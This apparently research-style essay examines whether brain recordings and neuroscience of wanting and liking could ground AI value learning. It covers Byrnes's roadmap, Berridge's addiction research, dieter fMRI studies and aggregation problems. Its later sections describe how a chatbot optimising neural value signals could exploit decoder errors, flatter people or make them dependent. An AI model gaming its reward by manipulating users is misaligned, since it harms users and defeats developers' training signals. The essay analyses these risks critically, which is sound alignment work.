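Similar innate reward systems produce very different adults. The roadmap notes that even identical twins can lead very different lives. This is a nearly decisive objection to inferring the innate reward system if the goal is to learn a particular person's value function. It matters less to Byrnes, who wants to create an AI system with good values that needn't match any one person's. But he still needs to know which values will emerge, and he accepts that people from different cultures grow up with systematically different ideas of a good life.

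Human drives also include aggression, lust for power and pleasure in other people's misfortunes, so the roadmap proposes copying only the useful features. In *Two paths forward* (2026), Byrnes says that the circuits for compassion and for enjoying others' misfortunes seem to be separable, so developers could weaken one and strengthen the other. However, he expects side effects and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. Developers would also have to decide which drives to keep, a value judgement that knowledge of the circuits can't settle. No known person has had the edited set of drives, so there is no human example of how such a system would behave. A system with greatly strengthened compassion, for instance, might find all human distress unbearable and prefer to keep everyone sedated.

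Another objection is that innate drives may produce human values only in someone who has a human upbringing, just as a loving human home isn't enough for wolves or chimpanzees, which lack the right instincts. Byrnes agrees that both matter, and thinks that raising an AI system in a human family would probably work if it had the right social instincts, but it might be too slow. If the system ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could live through 20 years in about a week, but 5,000 hours of conversation with its family would still take seven months without a break. He suggests that it could learn mostly by watching sped-up videos of people, though he isn't sure this would work.

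A good upbringing might not last either. Children often behave differently once they leave home, and an AI system that keeps learning could do the same. A commenter on *Neuroscience and Alignment* compared human morality to a puddle that fits its hole because the hole shaped it. The same drives in a much larger brain with different surroundings could produce a different morality. The post's author replied that most people would still keep the drive not to kill their friends and family. That may be true, but Byrnes himself says developers can't rely on the human example, because an AI system will differ from every human in some respects. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which doesn't exist yet.

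The approach also depends on how AI develops. Byrnes thinks language models won't reach general intelligence and that researchers will eventually build something more like a brain. The Asterisk essay concedes that if he is wrong, his model has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years but has little confidence in that range. The essay estimates that refining and testing his theory would take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. If the forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027 are right, those results would probably come too late.

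## Whether a neural value signal shows what a person values

Even if a device could read the value signals in an adult's brain without error, an AI system that used it would still need an account of how those signals relate to the person's values. There is good evidence that wanting can occur without enjoyment, and people often want or enjoy things they wish they didn't.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure, and most emotion researchers still wrote as if it did throughout the 1990s. Kent Berridge believed it too until his own experiments changed his mind in the late 1980s, as he recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). He measured pleasure from facial expressions, which don't depend on what an animal chooses. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar faces.

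*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eager to eat, but they showed no sign that they enjoyed the food more.

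Berridge calls this dopamine-driven pull incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire. "Wanting" and considered desire usually go together, but addiction can separate them. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to reminders of the drug, and the change can last for years. Their "wanting" grows even if their pleasure doesn't. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. A device that measured incentive salience would report that an addict values the drug very highly, even if he sincerely wants to quit.

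Dopamine can also create new urges. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, some of which become compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Berridge reports that these compulsions typically decline when patients reduce or stop the medication, so it would be odd to treat them as a change in what the patients value.

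*Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers used a laser to stimulate neurons in rats' amygdalas whenever the animals came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Control rats received fewer than two shocks a day on average and learned to stay away. The stimulated rats received about 14 a day and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. Their contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter of the earlier level when the researchers switched the laser off, and rose again when it was switched back on. About 40% of the stimulated rats never worked for the laser on its own but were still strongly attracted to the rod, so they were not simply seeking the laser.

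Dopamine does seem to affect some pleasures. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a review, cites an experiment in which a drug that raises dopamine increased people's responses to music and a drug that blocks it reduced them. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows reward value, and that the exceptions often involve artificial or pathological changes to dopamine. If so, confusing wanting with reward value would do little harm when someone is choosing a snack, but more with addiction, where behaviour is already misleading and people would most want help from brain data.

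Wanting and liking can also separate more mildly in healthy people. In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018) had 28 people rate how much they wanted and liked everyday items, then play a game in which they won half of them. Afterwards, people wanted the won items less and liked the lost items less. Their liking for the won items and their wanting for the lost items did not change.

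In the scanner, vmPFC activity mainly followed wanting and central OFC activity mainly followed liking. Ventral striatum activity followed whichever the person was judging. The differences in the frontal areas were modest, and one was no longer significant when the researchers used brain regions defined by other studies. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* found a similar frontal pattern, but *The Neural Correlates of Desire* cites an earlier study of chocolate in which medial OFC activity followed pleasantness rather than wanting.

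If Weber and colleagues are right, the brain areas that Donoso suggests using to train chatbots supply different signals. A chatbot trained on signals from the vmPFC might learn to make people want more of its answers, while one trained on signals from the central OFC might learn to make its answers pleasant. What a chatbot learned from the ventral striatum would depend on the question its raters had in mind.

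### Dieters in the scanner

Self-control raises a related problem, because a dieter can want and like a cake and still decide against it. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned 37 dieters as they rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. Each dieter then chose between each food and a reference food they had rated neutral on both. One of these choices was carried out, so the dieters had to take them all seriously.

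Nineteen of the dieters turned down most foods that were tasty but unhealthy, and the other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, vmPFC activity was higher the more strongly people chose the food. It reflected both health and taste in the first group but only taste in the second. Hare and colleagues concluded that in self-control, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), an area nearer the top and side of the frontal lobe, changes the value signal in the vmPFC.

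*Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 80 people. The vmPFC signal again rose with the strength of people's choices. It also reflected how healthy the food was in the self-controlled group but not in the other group. However, the difference between the groups was not significant, and the original study had not tested it. Only six people met the original definition of self-control, so the researchers had to relax it to get a group of 15. They found no strong support for the role of the dlPFC.

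The vmPFC result is the more reliable one, and it complicates value learning. If the signal reflects whatever is driving the current choice, then when a dieter gives in to cake, her vmPFC signal will favour cake. The recording would match her behaviour but would not show the goal she had when she joined the study.

A neural value signal might depend on when it is recorded. Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice* describes people who caught themselves only after they had started to go for a food. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* reports that the vmPFC can keep tracking taste when a person's goal is to ignore it, while the dlPFC represents the food's value in line with the goal. This regulation can take extra time, and its effect fades once the person stops concentrating on the goal. If a dieter is offered cake, an early recording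 might therefore favour eating it, a slightly later one might favour refusing it, and one from the next day might favour eating it again. fMRI is probably too slow to separate the early signal from the slightly later one.

The experimenter can also influence the value signal. In Caltech's account of the 2009 study, one of the researchers suggests that mentioning that ice cream is unhealthy just before offering it might lower its value. If so, a system could change the value signal it measures by choosing what to mention first.

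### Butlin's test

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) asks which of these ways of valuing things an AI system should learn. He proposes a basic test, by which a set of a person's values is a bad target if a life that scores highly by those values would not be good for the person. He adds that we should be wary of any target by which a life of direct brain stimulation would score highly, or a life spent in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any experience its user would enjoy.

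The first two columns below follow Butlin's classification, and the third applies his test to it:

| Way of valuing | Examples | What a high-scoring life might include |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Dispositions to choose one thing over another | Every relapse and impulse purchase |
| Evaluative attitudes | Desires, intentions, beliefs about what is good | Goals that rest on false beliefs |
| Values computed below awareness | The action and outcome values of reinforcement learning | Whatever past rewards have trained the person to pursue |
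| Innate dispositions | Taking pleasure in things, reward functions | Simulated or stimulated pleasure |

Butlin concentrates on innate reward functions, which he regards as a person's most fundamental values because the others are learned from them. He is fairly sympathetic to the idea that they show what a person values. A life rich in innate rewards would contain food, good relationships and little injury or illness. It would probably contain knowledge and skill too, because some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. But the brain generates its own reward signals, so a person with an electrode in the right place might receive very high reward. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory.

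Butlin's test is useful for ruling out targets, but it covers only what is good for the person concerned. The father wants his daughter to still be able to swim after his death, though this will not benefit him. The woman wants the coat but refuses it because of the factory, for the sake of strangers. A target could pass the test and leave out both values.

### What people endorse on reflection

Many philosophers would say a person's values are what they endorse on reflection. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants his desire to abstain to win. On this view, he struggles against the craving, and his wish to be free of it shows what he values. The view also explains the coat example. The woman does want the coat, but she has thought about the factory and doesn't want to act on that desire.

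Reflective endorsement doesn't rule out learning values from the brain, because reflection is also brain activity, even if people can report its results. When the woman thinks about the factory and puts the coat back, some process in her brain causes this, and a good enough recording would include it. Researchers would therefore have to look for the activity involved in endorsing a desire, as well as for the desire itself.

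A neural recording would add little if it only led to the same conclusion as the person's own statement. It might help when that statement is insincere or inaccurate. Berridge argues that people often report what they think they should feel, and that trying to put a feeling into words can distort it.

A person's hidden emotional reactions are not always a better guide to their values than what they report. Berridge cites research on implicit prejudice, in which reaction times reveal biases in people who consider themselves unprejudiced. This is good evidence that reports miss some emotional reactions. But a system that treated those reactions as the person's real values would learn a prejudice that the person rejects.

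Reflection can also be the worse guide to what a person values. A man brought up to believe that dancing is sinful may condemn his love of it every time he thinks about it. His enjoyment could be better evidence of what he will value in ten years, when he has left his church. Some alignment researchers want AI systems to work out what people would endorse if they knew more and thought more clearly. Around 2010, at least one of them expected neuroscience to do much of this by uncovering the procedure people actually use to make decisions, but hardly anyone seems to have tried this approach.

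Somebody has to decide whether to use a person's first reaction, her considered view or the view she would reach after a year of argument. More recordings can't settle this, because all of these are real states of her brain. She is the obvious person to decide, although her decision may vary with the time of day. She could set a rule when she is calm, such as "ignore what I want after midnight", and be free to change it the next day. Her words would then take priority over her brain data. That seems right to me as a default, but it won't help someone who cannot communicate.

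### Where the labels come from

A decoder has to learn what each pattern of brain activity means, usually from what people say or choose, a process Long called "grounding" the signals. If those reports and choices are wrong in a consistent way, the decoder will learn the same mistakes.

Suppose a dieter scores foods from −2 to 2 for taste and for health. On reflection she gives the two equal weight, but at the counter health counts only a quarter as much as taste:

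| | Taste | Health | Value on reflection | Value at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Apple | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

A decoder trained on her choices at the counter will assign the two equal value. Collecting more choices will not correct this. If each label also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 labels reduces that error to 0.1, but the estimate for cake will still be 1.5 too high.

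Reports and choices can also contradict each other. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A decoder would assign the dose no value if trained on their reports and some value if trained on their choices, and the brain data can't show which labels to use.

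Labels can even affect where in the brain researchers look. For each person, Hare and colleagues used the point in the vmPFC where activity best matched that person's own choices. When Scholz and colleagues averaged over the whole region instead, the effects became much smaller. As a check, they also applied a procedure similar to Hare and colleagues' to white matter, the brain's wiring, where successful and failed self-control should not differ, and still found a difference.

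One reply to Long's post suggested reading many reactions at once, such as how funny, gross or embarrassing something is, because nobody can introspect along fifteen scales at the same time. That could be useful, but people would have to label each scale separately. The facial expressions Berridge studied show that labels don't always have to come from words or choices. These expressions work well as labels for reactions to sugar, but a preference for living near one's mother has no characteristic facial expression.

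### Combining different people's signals

Grounding is even harder when a system serves more than one person. Butlin mentions an AI system that learns what many people value and promotes some aggregate of it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this social choice problem among the difficulties of aligning AI with preferences. Brain data might seem to help by measuring everyone's values on one physical scale.

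Suppose a town must choose between a park and a road. One woman's signal is 8 for the park and 2 for the road, and one man's is 3 for the park and 5 for the road. If the signals are added, the park wins 11 to 7. But the strength of an fMRI signal can vary between people for reasons unrelated to value. If the man's readings were four times as large, the road would win 22 to 20. Rescaling everyone's readings to the same range would produce a tie, because it gives each person an equal say however much they care. That may be fair, but it is a political decision that can't be derived from the recordings.

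### When a system optimises the signal

All these errors become more serious if an AI system tries to maximise the signal, because choosing options with high readings also favours options whose value the decoder overestimates. Suppose the values of a chatbot's possible answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the decoder's errors are equally large and independent of value, with both normally distributed. If the chatbot tries 1,000 answers and picks the one with the highest reading, that reading will average about 4.6, but the answer's value will average about 2.3. The best of the 1,000 answers would have an average value of about 3.2.

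That loss is tolerable, but rare large errors are worse. Suppose one answer in 10,000 produces an enormous reading without helping anyone. A person who compares ten answers will almost never see such an answer, but a system that searches a million will find about a hundred.

Even with a perfect decoder, the system could change the brain activity it measures. It might learn to flatter people, to show them something tempting just before asking a question, or to make them dependent on the system. The rats that sought out electric shocks show how far such a signal can diverge from an animal's interests. In related experiments, the same laser stimulation made rats pursue whichever reward the researchers had paired with it, sugar or cocaine, and ignore the other.

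Other measured signals have the same weakness. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a proposal to take AI rewards from signals that systems find in the world instead of from human judgments. *Reward is not the optimization target*, however, argues that trained agents need not come to value their reward signal. On this account, rewards strengthen whatever patterns of thought and behaviour came before them, so a chatbot trained on brain signals might never form the goal of raising those signals. This offers some reassurance about elaborate schemes to manipulate people's brains, but not about flattery. If flattery raised the signal during training, training would strengthen the habit of flattering, whatever the chatbot's goals were.

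A safer design would treat the signal as evidence of value, as the joint likelihood does, rather than maximise it. If the system's model includes both good answers and flattery as possible causes of a high reading, the system gains nothing by using flattery to raise it. The design still needs a correct link function, the model of what causes the signal.

This is why the commenter on Long's post wanted value-learning schemes backed by an argument that more data about people leads to better outcomes. The commenter also wondered whether brain data might push a system towards describing people in physical terms instead of psychological ones. This is a realistic concern, because a system trained only to predict recordings could do very well by modelling neurons and blood flow, without representing anything the person would recognise as a value. A good scheme would need a basis for preferring explanations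 in terms of beliefs and desires, and some account of what people want their desires to be.

### Whether knowing human values is the hard part

Even if everything above goes well, niplav's objection that a better description of human values would not help much if nobody knows how to get an AI system to pursue them still applies. Language models already judge most everyday cases well, and more capable systems will presumably understand people even better.

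Developers may not need a detailed description of a person's values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* distinguishes a minimalist form of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from more ambitious forms. *What is the alignment problem* treats human values as the ultimate target but suggests that developers might start with other targets, such as corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. Neither minimalist alignment nor corrigibility requires knowing whether a particular woman loves coffee more than the gym.

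One reply is that even a very capable system can't answer a question that its evidence doesn't settle, such as whether the man in the canteen values cake or acts on impulse. This reply is sound, but it concerns how well a system serves individuals, not whether it is safe.

A more direct reply is that developers still need a way to direct the system. A model may contain the information that flattery is bad for people and still flatter them if raters reward it. Training depends on the score that developers give the model, and information inside the model doesn't automatically make that score more accurate. Brain data could do so by showing, for example, that raters approved an answer without reading it properly. But using the data in the score exposes it to all the problems of optimisation. The data might be more useful for checking finished models, with developers keeping the recordings out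 of training so that no model learns to produce the brain responses they capture.

I think niplav is largely right about priorities. Better knowledge of people's values would improve a system that already tries to act on them, but it would do little to make a system try. It could even make a system with the wrong goals more dangerous, and niplav separately warns against giving such systems access to people's neural states. A recording that shows when a man is about to give in to cake could help him resist, but a seller could use it equally well to time an offer.
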